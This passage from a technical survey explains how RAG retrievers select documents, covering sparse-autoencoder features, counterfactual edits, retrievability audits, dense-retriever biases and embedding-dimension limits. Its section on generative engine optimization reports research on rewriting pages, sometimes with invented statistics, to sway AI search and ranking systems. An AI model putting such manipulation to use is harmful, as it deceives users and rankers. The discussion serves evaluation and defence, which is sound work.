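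The substitute often retrieves less well on unfamiliar collections. These are the NDCG@10 scores, multiplied by 100, that Bouchacourt and Brison report for BGE:

| Collection | Original embeddings | SAE, 64 active | SAE, 256 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used in training) | 53.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
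| R2MED Biology | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 |

With 64 active features, as in the two worked cases, the SAE did worse than the original on all five unfamiliar collections. With 256, it did slightly better on two of them. The losses were larger for Google's Gemini embeddings, where the score on R2MED Medical Sciences fell from 52.5 to 39.6 with 64 active features.

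The SAE outperformed BGE on CURE because it was trained on CURE's relevance labels. Without the contrastive term, the SAE with 64 active features scored about five points below BGE. The improvement doesn't help explain why BGE selected a document, because it comes from ranking documents differently than BGE does.

The SAE's ranking can differ from the one it is meant to explain. In one example, the query was "Is smoking during pregnancy harmful to child and mother?" The original BGE embeddings put a passage on birth defects first, and none of their first five results was relevant. The SAE moved two relevant passages from seventh and tenth place to third and fourth. A feature that concerns women and mothers helps explain the change. It added 0.068 and 0.045 to the scores of the relevant passages, and nothing to those of two passages about fathers who smoke. But the SAE ranked the birth-defects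 passage sixth, so its features can't explain why BGE put that passage first.

Before showing such an explanation, an engineer should at least check that both retrievers put the two documents in the same order. Overall agreement between the rankings isn't enough, because most of the order can stay the same while the first few results, which reach the generator, change. Park and colleagues found that with 32 active features, SimLM's results and those of the rebuilt embeddings had a rank correlation of about 0.93, yet NDCG@10 on one set of queries fell from 0.714 to 0.589.

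Another way to remove the mismatch is to retrieve documents with the features themselves. Park and colleagues replaced the word counts in the BM25 formula with feature activations. On MS MARCO, their system had an MRR of 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for ordinary BM25. For a query about when a pregnant woman's womb rises above the pelvis, it found a passage containing "uterus" through features such as "Uterine anatomy and health significance". *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also proposes indexing documents by SAE features instead of SPLADE's vocabulary terms, partly because features need not belong to one language. In such systems the features fully account for the score, but a company would have to replace its existing retriever to use one.

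### Testing the concepts on the original embedding

Researchers can also keep the original retriever and test whether the SAE's features affect its scores. Kang and colleagues did this by strengthening features and measuring how the search results changed. For a query about the main focus of a university education, strengthening a feature for jobs and salaries raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. In a larger test, strengthening features improved retrieval. But as Bouchacourt and Brison point out, Kang and colleagues used the relevant documents both to choose the features and to measure the improvement. Kang and colleagues themselves call the link between features and results "correlational, rather than causal".

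Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, edit the document's original embedding instead. They take the features that a query and a document share and find the directions of those features in the SAE's decoder. One edit erases the part of the embedding that lies along these directions, and another retains that part and removes the rest. With b as the decoder's constant term and Π as the projection onto the chosen directions, the edited embeddings are

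erased: d − Π(d − b)

retained: b + Π(d − b)

They scale each result to length 1 and compute its cosine similarity with the unchanged query embedding, using the retriever's own formula.

In the parental-leave example, chunk C had the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a score of 0.64 before the rotation. If we take b as zero, the only feature it shares with the query is parental leave, the first number. If we erase that feature, the score falls to 0. If we keep only that feature, the score rises to 0.8, because the unrelated content in the third number no longer takes up part of the embedding's length.

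Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with the e5-large retriever on seven datasets, including news, dialogue and arguments. Erasing the shared features lowered the average similarity on all seven, and keeping only those features raised it. Features that were active for the document but not for the query had the opposite effect overall. This is better evidence about the original retriever than a table of codes, because the scores come from its own embeddings.

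The shared features also had stronger effects than those from an ordinary SAE. The researchers matched the number of features for each pair of texts, but the comparison still somewhat favoured Xetrieval because it could choose the strongest features from its own list, while the ordinary SAE had to use all its shared features.

The change in score after erasing a feature can differ from the feature's contribution to the score. In the parental-leave example, "contractors" supplies 0.576 of chunk B's score of 0.80. Yet if we erase it, B's embedding becomes (0.28, 0, 0), which also scores 0.80 after scaling to length 1. We would wrongly conclude that the feature didn't matter. Such cases matter less when results are averaged over many pairs, as in the experiments, but they make the test risky for explaining a single score.

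### Features from derived views

Xetrieval's lists of reasons are more specific than those of an ordinary SAE. In one example, the query concerns Marx's account of profit and the document discusses how employers extract surplus value from workers. The ordinary SAE's shared features were "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval's three shared features were about capitalist employment, surplus value and profit, and the distribution of income, which come much closer to explaining the match.

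The improvement comes from additional versions of each document. For about 12,000 training documents, Cai and colleagues had a language model write a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. They then trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. To explain a score, Xetrieval applies the SAE to the original embedding and the three predicted ones, called elicited views. A feature counts as shared if it is active for the query and for at least one of these four embeddings.

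As a result, some of the cited features are active only in the derived views, which the retriever never compared with the query when it ranked the document. This is true of 2 of the 3 features in the Marx example, and of 7 of the 13 in the four examples that Cai and colleagues publish. A small network may also have learned what texts of a certain kind usually contain, and added a plausible concept that contributed little to the score.

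Cai and colleagues have a partial answer, because they edit the original embedding, which can point partly in a feature's direction even when that feature is missing from the document's sparse code. But they edit all the chosen features together, so a set can pass the test even if one member has no effect. Before telling a user that a particular concept mattered, an engineer should test that concept separately, remembering that scaling can hide its effect.

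An engineer could also add the derived views to the retriever. The views would then help determine the ranking, so features found only in them could be true reasons for it. When Cai and colleagues summed the query's similarities to the original embedding and all three views, e5-large's average NDCG@10 over the seven datasets rose from 61.5 to 64.2.

### Embeddings made of answers to questions

Another approach chooses named features at the start instead of naming them after training. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) describes embeddings in which each number is a language model's answer to a yes/no question about the text. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) gives the example "Apple is a technology company," whose embedding is (1, 0, 0) if the answers to three questions are yes, no and no.

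If each number in an embedding records the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the dot product of two embeddings is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts. To explain why chunk A scored above chunk B, one could list the questions answered "yes" for the query and A but "no" for B, and those answered "yes" for the query and B but "no" for A. The meaning of each number is known from its question, although the list may be very long.

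In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the explanation of a match. They sorted 6.8 million texts into groups and subdivided them until they had four levels. At each level, a language model wrote questions that should get a "yes" for texts in one group and a "no" for texts in others. The top level has 213 general questions and the fourth has 13,914 specific ones. To explain a match, the system replaces specific questions with more general ones that cover them, so the reader has fewer to check.

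This makes the list easier to read but can hide important concepts. For example, one query asks what level of blood pressure is too low, and a passage gives figures. Both get a "yes" for whether they concern health or medical conditions. The question about commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds gets a "yes" for the passage but a "no" for the query, so the subject of the query adds nothing to the score.

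The answers are also harder to interpret than the questions. Asking a language model thousands of questions about every chunk would be too expensive, so Oda and colleagues trained a small network for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary dense embedding. Explaining why a network answered "yes" for a particular text would still require analyzing that embedding.

The largest drawback is lower accuracy. On six retrieval datasets, the fourth-level questions averaged an NDCG@10 of 31.6, compared with 58.0 for an OpenAI embedding model. With only the 213 general questions, the average fell to 6.4. BM25, whose scores are at least as easy to explain, averaged 43.2. The questions did slightly better than BM25 on MS MARCO (69.7 to 68.4) but much worse on SciFact (25.4 to 68.7), where the task is to find evidence for scientific claims. This is probably because even thousands of prepared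 questions can't cover the details that distinguish one scientific finding from another.

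## Finding what would have changed the selection

Breaking down a score explains a selection, but it doesn't directly show what to do differently. In the parental-leave example, chunk A (on employees) outscored chunk B (on contractors) by 0.136, and a modest change to either the query or chunk B would have reversed the order.

Take the query first. Subtracting B's embedding from A's gives (0.68, −0.68, 0), so for any query with the embedding (q₁, q₂, q₃),

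A's score − B's score = 0.68 × (q₁ − q₂)

A therefore beats B exactly when the query's first number, for parental leave, exceeds its second, for contractors. The employee's query was (0.8, 0.6, 0). A query of (0.6, 0.8, 0) would have put B first, with a score of 0.936 to A's 0.80, but a smaller change would have been enough. The two chunks tie at about (0.707, 0.707, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with her original query, and any further shift toward contractors puts B first.

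The other possibility is to change B. If someone rewrote it to say more about parental leave, and its embedding became (0.6, 0.8, 0), its score would rise from 0.80 to 0.96, above A's 0.936.

Both are counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have moved a document across the cutoff. For a document d that missed the top k, the search is for one of these:

- the document d′ closest to d such that rank(q, d′) ≤ k
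- the query q′ closest to q such that rank(q′, d) ≤ k

Testing a candidate edit only requires rerunning the retrieval and checking the new ranking, so the method works without access to the model's parameters and can cover a retriever and a reranker together. But people can only change the embedding indirectly, by editing the text, and they can't predict exactly where a new sentence will move a chunk in the embedding space, so the method has to try many edits.

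### Removing sentences and adding query words

Two groups applied this idea to document ranking early in 2023. In *CREDENCE*, Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023) demonstrated an interactive tool that offers three kinds of automatic explanation and an editor where users can try their own changes. They used it with monoT5, a reranker built from a language model.

CREDENCE's running example is a search for "covid outbreak" that ranks a fake news article, which claims that vaccines contain 5G tracking microchips, third out of ten. To explain why the article was selected, CREDENCE looks for the fewest sentences whose removal would push it out of the top ten. It tries removing single sentences, then pairs, and so on, starting each round with the sentences that contain the most query words. Removing two sentences, which mention "covid" and "outbreak", drops the article to 11th.

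This order of search guarantees that no smaller set of sentences would have worked, but it can be slow. A document of 20 sentences has 20 single sentences, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to remove, and the ranker has to run again for each set tried.

CREDENCE adds words from the document to the query, starting with those that are frequent in the document and rare in the other results. The article rises to second place for "covid outbreak 5G" and to first for "covid outbreak 5G microchip". Adding words to the query is more useful for explaining why the system left a document out, since removing sentences only shows how a selected document could have been left out.

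CREDENCE can also look for an existing document that is similar but wasn't selected. In this example, it finds a near copy of the fake article that lacks the words "covid" and "outbreak" and ranks outside the top ten. This suggests that the ranker depended heavily on those two words. Rorseth and colleagues published a demonstration, so they give no figures for how often any of these searches succeeds.

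*CFE2* (Xu, Lamba and colleagues, 2023) edits only the query, because a user can change a query but not the documents. It takes the top result and a lower one, blanks out the most important word of the query, and has a small language model fill the gap using the lower document as context. If the two documents don't swap order, it blanks out one more word. When several edits work, it picks the most fluent.

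Xu and colleagues tested their query-editing method on a dense retriever with five datasets, comparing the first result with each of the next four. It reversed the order of between 99.8% and 100% of the pairs, usually in well under a second. But reversing a pair is easy. Using a sentence from the lower document as the query did so for at least 98.6% of pairs on every dataset. The method's main advantage is that its edited queries stayed closer to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.97, against 0.83 to 0.86 for the copied sentences. Reversing a pair doesn't guarantee that the lower document would reach the top of the list, because the new query changes the scores of all the other documents too.

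### Which missing words kept a document out

Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, start from the document that missed the top k and ask which words it lacked. Instead of running the ranker on every candidate edit, they build a cheap imitation of it for the query at hand:

1. Take the top k documents and an equal number that didn't make the cut, including the one to explain.
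2. Choose the ten most important words of each document. Together these form a vocabulary of roughly 150 to 180 words, and each document becomes a list of counts for those words.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict from the counts whether a document is in the top k.
4. Search for altered counts that the classifier would place in the top k.
5. Keep a version that only adds words. The added words are the explanation.

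Step 4 produces several versions c₁ to cₙ at once by minimising

loss = average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from d − λ₂ × diversity

The first term is small when the classifier puts the altered documents in the top k, and the second is small when they stay close to the original document d. The last term rewards altered versions that differ from one another. Chandna and Sen set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.5.

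They then added the words to the real documents and ran the real rankers. They used 100 queries from each of their three collections and, for each query, five documents from outside the top ten. This table gives the percentage of documents that rose in rank with the better of two classifiers. The last column is for a simple alternative, which adds whatever query words the passage lacks.

| Ranker | MS MARCO passages | MS MARCO documents | TREC Robust | Query words only, passages |
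|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 69% | 57% | 64% | 50% |
| DRMM | 72% | 62% | 65% | 48% |
| DSSM | 62% | 53% | 59% | 49% |
| ColBERT | 75% | 72% | 74% | 56% |
| MonoT5 | 82% | 74% | 75% | 52% |
| SPLADE | 80% | 71% | 73% | 49% |

These percentages don't show how often the added words would have got a document selected, because any rise in rank counts as a success. A document that moved from 60th to 55th would count, though it would still be missing from the prompt.

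The explanations are also long, typically 8 to 19 words, because Chandna and Sen don't require the smallest set. For the query "what law repealed prohibition?", the list for one passage had 16 terms, including "Maine", "Irish" and "riot", and would be hard to turn into a reason. Copying prominent words from the five best documents sometimes worked as well as Chandna and Sen's method. On TREC Robust, it raised 75% of documents for MonoT5, the same as their method, and 74% for SPLADE, one point more. DSSM, a neural model from 2013, is the closest of the six to today's dense retrievers, and it had the lowest success rates.

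### Counterfactuals in RAG systems

Most later work on RAG applies the method to the answer. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) applies the idea behind CREDENCE to the generator by looking for the fewest sources whose removal changes the answer. It also tests the effect of reordering the sources. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) looks for rules linking the presence of particular sources to the output, such as "whenever chunk A is in the prompt, the answer is 16 weeks". Neither paper explains why the retriever selected those sources.

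*Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025) covers the retriever. Its method weights each word of the chunk by how much the score changes when that word is removed. An engineer would still have to check whether any removal moves the chunk across the cutoff.

For searches run by agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes removing each of the ten documents shown at every search step and rerunning the agent separately for each one.

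Engineers can also use counterfactuals to repair a retriever. *RePair* (2026) starts from an item that the retriever wrongly returned and edits only the detail that makes it wrong. In the parental-leave example, this would mean rewriting A to cover contractors instead of employees. The edited version becomes a positive training example. Unlike ordinary labels, the pair isolates the detail that made the original wrong, because the two texts are otherwise almost identical.

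### Good and bad counterfactuals

Xu and colleagues want an edited query to reverse the order, stay close to the original in meaning, read naturally and be quick to generate. If the document is edited instead, the new text must also be true. Suppose contractors at the company get no parental leave. Adding "Contractors get no parental leave" to B would make it a better answer, but adding "Contractors get 16 weeks' parental leave" would make it a false one. A dense retriever may score the two versions almost equally, given how little the contradictions tested by Abrishamchian and colleagues changed the scores. Someone who knows the facts therefore has to check whether an edit is true, even if it raises the document's rank.

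A counterfactual that meets all these conditions can still mislead, because there are often several equally small edits, and showing only one makes it look like the cause. When Rorseth and colleagues asked CREDENCE for seven ways to extend the "covid outbreak" query, it returned seven. In the parental-leave example, B would also have reached the generator if k had been 2, or if someone had trimmed A. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which concerns facts missing from summaries, deals with a related problem by averaging the effects of several replacements, because a single result may depend on the replacement chosen. For a ranking, showing two or three different edits side by side would probably help more.

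Some edits work only because of a quirk in the model. For the query "what is a caret?", the words that raised one passage in MonoT5's ranking were "display", "diamond" and "weight". The last two suggest that the model, or perhaps the person who typed the query, confused "caret" with "carat". Finding this out is useful to a developer, but an author who took it as advice would add irrelevant text about diamonds to a page about punctuation.

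After the rewrite, B ranks first with a score of 0.96 to A's 0.936, but A could change too. If A gained a paragraph on contractors and its embedding became (0.8, 0.6, 0), A would score 1 and B would be second again, with no change in B's text. A counterfactual about a document holds for one query and one version of the corpus, so an explanation should give the date of both.

### When authors use the explanation

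An edit that explains why a document was omitted can also be used to get it selected. Chandna and Sen compared their method with PRADA, an attack that swaps words in a document to push it up a ranking. On MS MARCO passages, PRADA raised 74% of documents for ColBERT and 80% for MonoT5, while the edits from their explanations raised 75% and 82%. Both methods give the ranker edited text, but Chandna and Sen distinguish them by purpose, since an attacker wants to deceive the ranker and an explanation is meant to show what a document lacked.

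Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of making such edits to web pages so that AI search systems select, cite or recommend them. Its best-known claim, from the 2023 paper that named it, is that it can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, explains that the experimenters gave a language model five pages and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier text counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 40%. The page was already in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would have found it.

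Later tests were less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods in six areas, from shopping to news, and only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and area gave a significant improvement. The best method moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average in the citation order, while putting the product first in the prompt, with its text unchanged, moved it up 2.77 places. The gains from rewriting shrank as more competitors used the same method, and approached zero when all of them did. These results come from small models that are now old.

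Those experiments, too, began with pages that a search had already found. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, instead built a complete system with 171,003 web documents, a BM25 retriever, a reranker and a generator. They rewrote documents without reference to the query, put them back in the index and ran the search again. Averaged over ten rewriting methods, the results for changes to the main text were:

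| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the retriever's first 20 | 58% | 53% |
| In the reranker's first 10 | 100% | 84% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% |

The rewriting often removed the plain words that people search for. One version replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence". With a dense retriever the first figure fell only from 68% to 66%, presumably because embeddings are less affected by synonyms. The fall at the reranker is partly an artefact, since Kim and colleagues chose only documents that it had ranked in its top ten, so the number there could only fall. Still, 5.8% of the documents dropped from 10th to 11th place and out of the prompt, which shows that even a small change can matter near a cutoff.

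Better-targeted rewriting can work. Kim and colleagues put key names and numbers in titles and summaries and stated the main claim early. This raised the share of documents in the retriever's first 20 from 58% to 75%, and the share cited from 50% to 58%.

Feedback from the ranker may help even more. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, an original and five rewritten by different methods, with almost identical prices. The researchers gave three AI systems the pages' addresses and asked for a ranking. The version rewritten by CORE, a method that revises text based on how a model ranks it, came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

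CORE's advantage was real but inconsistent. Two systems chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE won 83% of the time when the addresses were shuffled for each brand, but only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. One order listed CORE first and the other last, so position alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Kong and colleagues supplied the addresses, so their experiment tested which known page a system would choose, not whether an open search would find the pages.

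Martinez reviewed 45 studies up to July 2026 and found none that showed a stable, lasting effect on being found across several platforms. Authors still seem to be rewriting pages for this purpose. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a detector on rewritten pages and applied it to 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini search results. It flagged 8.9% of the pages overall, including 7.0% of those modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those modified in 2026. The rise is better evidence of rewriting than the percentages themselves, which would be considerably inflated if the detector wrongly flagged even a few per cent of ordinary pages.

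### How much to tell authors

Whether a system should give authors counterfactual explanations depends partly on what authors can find out on their own. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that they rarely know which queries might retrieve their pages. Most of the methods that failed also lacked this information. CORE could learn from rankings, and an explanation naming the query, the winning competitor and the missing words would supply much of the same information. The methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that detailed explanations would make rewriting more effective.

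Rewriting a document so that it gets selected is good when the rewriting is honest. If the personnel department learns that document B lost because it hardly mentions parental leave, the department can add the rule for contractors, and the next employee will get a better answer. An accurate sentence about contractors passes the four tests Martinez proposes for telling honest rewriting from manipulation. The tests require that the facts and qualifications stay true, that any statistics, reviews and references be verifiable, that the text contain no hidden instructions to the model, and that the author disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

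Many GEO edits could add false or unsupported claims to a document. One method that Kong and colleagues tested prompts a language model to add compelling statistics and permits hypothetical ones. A fact-checking model flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions, including one that claimed an "18% improvement in heat retention". Some researchers now restrict what an edit can add. For example, the rewriting prompts in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) forbid invented quotations, sources and unverifiable numbers.

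Withholding explanations offers limited protection, because anyone who can afford thousands of queries can find effective edits by trial and error. It mostly disadvantages small publishers. The alternative is to make dishonest edits unprofitable. *Position* (2026) recommends that platforms keep paid influence separate from other evidence, require authors to disclose optimization, and demote sources that hide it. Fact-checking helps with part of the problem. When Kong and colleagues moved every flagged product below the others, products edited with invented statistics never came first. But CORE, which had only one flagged description, rose from 82.5% to 86.3% on ChatGPT in the equal-price test, because persuasive text doesn't have to contain false numbers.

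Full disclosure is easiest to justify inside an organisation, where the authors are colleagues and someone can correct a misleading edit. On the open web, it is safer to describe the missing subject than to give a list of words. "The selected pages give the rule for contractors, and yours doesn't" is enough for an author who knows the rule, but much less help to someone who only wants to know which phrases the ranker favours.

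## Finding documents that are missed again and again

The methods described so far explain one search at a time. The chunk on contractors' benefits may lose once because of how that question was worded, but if it loses in forty of the fifty searches it could have answered, the cause probably lies elsewhere, and the problem will affect most contractors who ask. Someone auditing a whole system needs to know which documents are repeatedly missed and what they have in common. An average score such as NDCG@10 can hide this pattern, because a small group of documents that the retriever nearly always misses barely lowers the average.

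### Counting how often a document comes up

How often a system returns a document is called its retrievability. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, trace the idea to a 2008 paper by Leif Azzopardi and Vishwa Vinay. Their method runs a large set of simulated queries through a search engine and computes, for each document d,

r(d) = Σ w(q) × hit(q, d)

where hit(q, d) is 1 if d is among the first k results for query q and 0 otherwise, and w(q) is a weight for how likely people are to type that query. To measure how unequal the results are, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With n documents in order from least to most retrieved, it is

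G = Σ (2i − n − 1) × r_i / (n × Σ r_i)

If a system returns four documents 1, 1, 2 and 6 times, G is (−3 − 1 + 2 + 18) / (4 × 10) = 0.4. It would be 0 if the system returned all four equally often.

Inequality isn't a fault in itself. A memo about parking at one office should come up less often than the leave policy. An auditor of a RAG system does better to count only the queries that a document could answer:

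retrievability of d = queries that d could answer and that return it / all queries that d could answer

The parking memo can then score 1 even if only three people ever ask about parking. But someone has to decide which queries each document could answer, a step the 2008 method didn't require.

### Short, early and literal texts

A low rate doesn't show what caused it. To isolate one possible cause, researchers can give the retriever two versions of a text that differ in only one respect. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built such pairs from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts and the sentences that state them. They turned each fact into a question, such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", and used 250 questions for each test.

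The brevity test compares the sentence containing the answer with the same sentence followed by more of the article. The position test puts the answer either first or last. The literal test changes only a name, so for "When was Seyhun born?" one version has "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". The repetition test adds two sentences that either repeat the name from the question or don't. Both versions always contain the answer, so a retriever that scored documents only on whether they contain it would score both the same.

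To measure a preference, they computed a paired t-statistic:

t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

A t value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on six retrievers published between 2021 and 2023, using 200 pairs for each preference. Because t grows with the number of pairs, the last column of this table converts it into the share of pairs in which the retriever would prefer the first version if the differences followed a bell curve.

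| Preferred version | Other version | Average t | Rough share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | 15.6 | 86% |
| Name as in the query | Variant of the name | 8.9 | 73% |
| Answer first | Answer last | 5.3 | 65% |
| Name repeated | Name not repeated | 5.2 | 64% |

The preference for short texts is by far the strongest. The figure for names is the least certain, because Fayyaz and colleagues got values between 13 and 17 in their own version of that test.

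Dense retrievers favor short texts, probably because they compress each text into one embedding, so sentences on other matters dilute the relevant one. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors and also found that length was the most common cause. Long documents contributed to 33 errors, too little weight on the answer to 19, failure to match variant wording to 11, and position to only two. Some errors had more than one cause.

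How much weight a retriever gives to the answer is worth testing separately. Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the sentence containing the answer with one that named the same subject but left out the answer. Some retrievers scored the version with the answer clearly higher. The original Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, scored that version lower on average.

They then combined several preferences in each pair of documents. The wrong document contains the subject's name twice and a sentence about the subject, but not the answer. For the question about the video game, that sentence is about the game's mixed reviews. The right document has the name of the game's publisher, but in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Guessing would pick the right document half the time, but the eight retrievers picked it in between 0.4% and 8% of pairs. The best was ReasonIR-8B,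 a much larger model than most of the others.

This test is deliberately harsh. It is understandable if a retriever that scores a text's overall subject ranks a page about a Nigerian town low. But similar chunks exist in ordinary corpora. For example, a staff handbook may have one line on contractors' leave in the middle of a page about something else, and the retriever may miss it for every question about contractors' leave.

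### Whether rewriting the query helps

Having a language model rewrite the user's question before the search might weaken these preferences. Goyal and colleagues compared simple rewriting with HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer instead of the question, and Query2Doc, which searches with both. Simple rewriting seemed to work best, cutting the average t over all four preferences by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. Query2Doc cut it by 30% and HyDE by 20%.

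But t can fall for two reasons. The average difference between the two versions may shrink, which is the aim, or the differences may vary more, which raises the standard deviation in the formula. If the average difference stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, t halves even though the retriever is as biased as before.

To find out which had happened, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the scores correlated with each feature. After simple rewriting, the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373%, though from only 0.11, and the correlation with repetition rose by 112%. The preference for short texts weakened a little. Much of the 54% therefore seems to be noise.

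The test with combined preferences supports this. Simple rewriting didn't change the scores of two of the three retrievers and raised the third, COCO-DR, from 2% to 3.6%. HyDE raised COCO-DR to 20%, and to 26% when the researchers first trained the language model on the article each pair came from. A working system couldn't do this training because it would have to know which article held the answer before searching for it.

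Goyal and colleagues conclude that a new query can correct some preferences, such as the one for literal matches, because these arise when the retriever compares the query with the document. Other preferences, especially the one for early mentions, are already in the document's embedding. This suggests that an auditor can quickly check a missed document by trying several quite different wordings of a question. If they all miss it, the fault is more likely in how the system splits or embeds the text than in how people ask.

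### Blind spots

Each of these tests checks a suspected cause. Taghavi and colleagues instead looked for entities, such as people, places and buildings, that a retriever misses across many queries, whatever the reason. They call these entities blind spots.

They drew a random sample of seven million entries from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. The first paragraph of the page represents the entity. The queries for an entity x are the other entities that Wikidata links to it, so a church might have "Romanesque architecture" as one of its queries. For each query, the retriever ranks 800 candidates, consisting of x and 799 entities with no direct link to the query. The Retrieval Probability Score is the share of queries for which x is among the first k:

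RPS(x) = (1 / number of related entities) × Σ hit(t, x)

where t runs over the related entities. With k = 50, an entity that the retriever ranked at random would score 50/800, or 0.0625. Contriever averaged about 0.11, which is less than twice that.

The test behind this seemingly terrible result differs from ordinary search in two ways. First, the queries are related Wikipedia entities rather than users' questions, and it isn't obvious that a paragraph on Romanesque architecture should bring up one particular church. Second, for retrievers that give access to individual token vectors, the researchers averaged only the vectors for the entity's name, whereas Contriever normally averages those for the whole text. The score is better suited to comparing entities with one another than to estimating how often real searches fail.

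Their more useful finding for auditing is that the embedding alone predicts much of the score. They trained a small model for each of eight retrievers to estimate an entity's score from its embedding, and the estimates had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 with the true scores. An engineer could use such a model to flag documents at risk of being missed before anyone searches for them.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. When Taghavi and colleagues sorted entities into low, middle and high scores, the model for Contriever put 80% in the right band. But because the average score was 0.11, at least two-thirds of the entities must be in the lowest band, so always answering "low" would be right at least two-thirds of the time. On average across the three bands, the model correctly identified 50% of the entities in each band, compared with 33% for guessing.

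To remedy this, they used a program that finds the named entities in each document, flags those with a predicted score below 0.3, fetches two Wikipedia paragraphs for each, and adds versions of the document with this background to the index. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions that need reasoning, this raised NDCG by an average of 3.4 points, from starting scores between 6 and 16. The gains on two other benchmarks were 6.8 and 1.7 points.

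Extra versions give a document extra chances to be found, so the gain might have little to do with blind spots. Taghavi and colleagues therefore tried adding other text. These are the NDCG@10 scores on three of BRIGHT's ten subjects:

| Text added | BGE-M3 | ReasonIR-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Random paragraphs | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| Background on randomly chosen entities | 11.5 | 17.2 |
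| Background on all entities | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Background on flagged entities only | 13.9 | 21.1 |

Random text hardly helped, so relevant background clearly matters, but it is less clear that flagging entities matters. For BGE-M3, the program flagged 95% of the entities in BRIGHT, so the last two rows describe almost the same treatment, and in another experiment the score for all entities was 13.3. The comparison for ReasonIR-8B is more convincing because the program flagged only 57% of the entities.

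### Whether geometry forces some omissions

Some documents may be missed regardless of training or rewriting because the embeddings have too few dimensions. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and four documents pointed north, east, south and west. The two documents closest to any query would always be neighbours, such as north and east. With k = 2, a question that needs both north and south would therefore always miss one.

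More dimensions help, and Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a minimum. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must score all k at least 2γ above all the rest, where γ is called the margin. If the embeddings have length 1 and d dimensions, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k), or "n choose k", is the number of such sets.

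The proof starts with two different sets, where document i is only in the first and document j is only in the second. The first set's query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second set's query must score j above i by 2γ. Queries whose scores differ this much must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

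For a million documents, k = 10 and a margin of 0.1, the lower bound is 52 dimensions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, so the bound alone explains few of the missed documents. Weller and colleagues argue that the true requirement is much higher. In an experiment without text, they had a computer adjust the embeddings directly until every pair of documents was the top two for some query. For 100 documents, the lower bound is 4 dimensions, but the computer needed about 19. Extending the trend, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions could cover all pairs for at most 250 million documents.

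Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a much more optimistic answer. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to

k × log(n/k)

is enough for the best margin that any number of dimensions allows, and that no smaller order will do. Because of the logarithm, the requirement grows very slowly. With k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies it by only 1.6.

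The best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.16 for k = 10 and 0.05 for k = 100. The margin of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues used is therefore too wide to achieve for k = 100 in a large corpus, however many dimensions the embeddings have.

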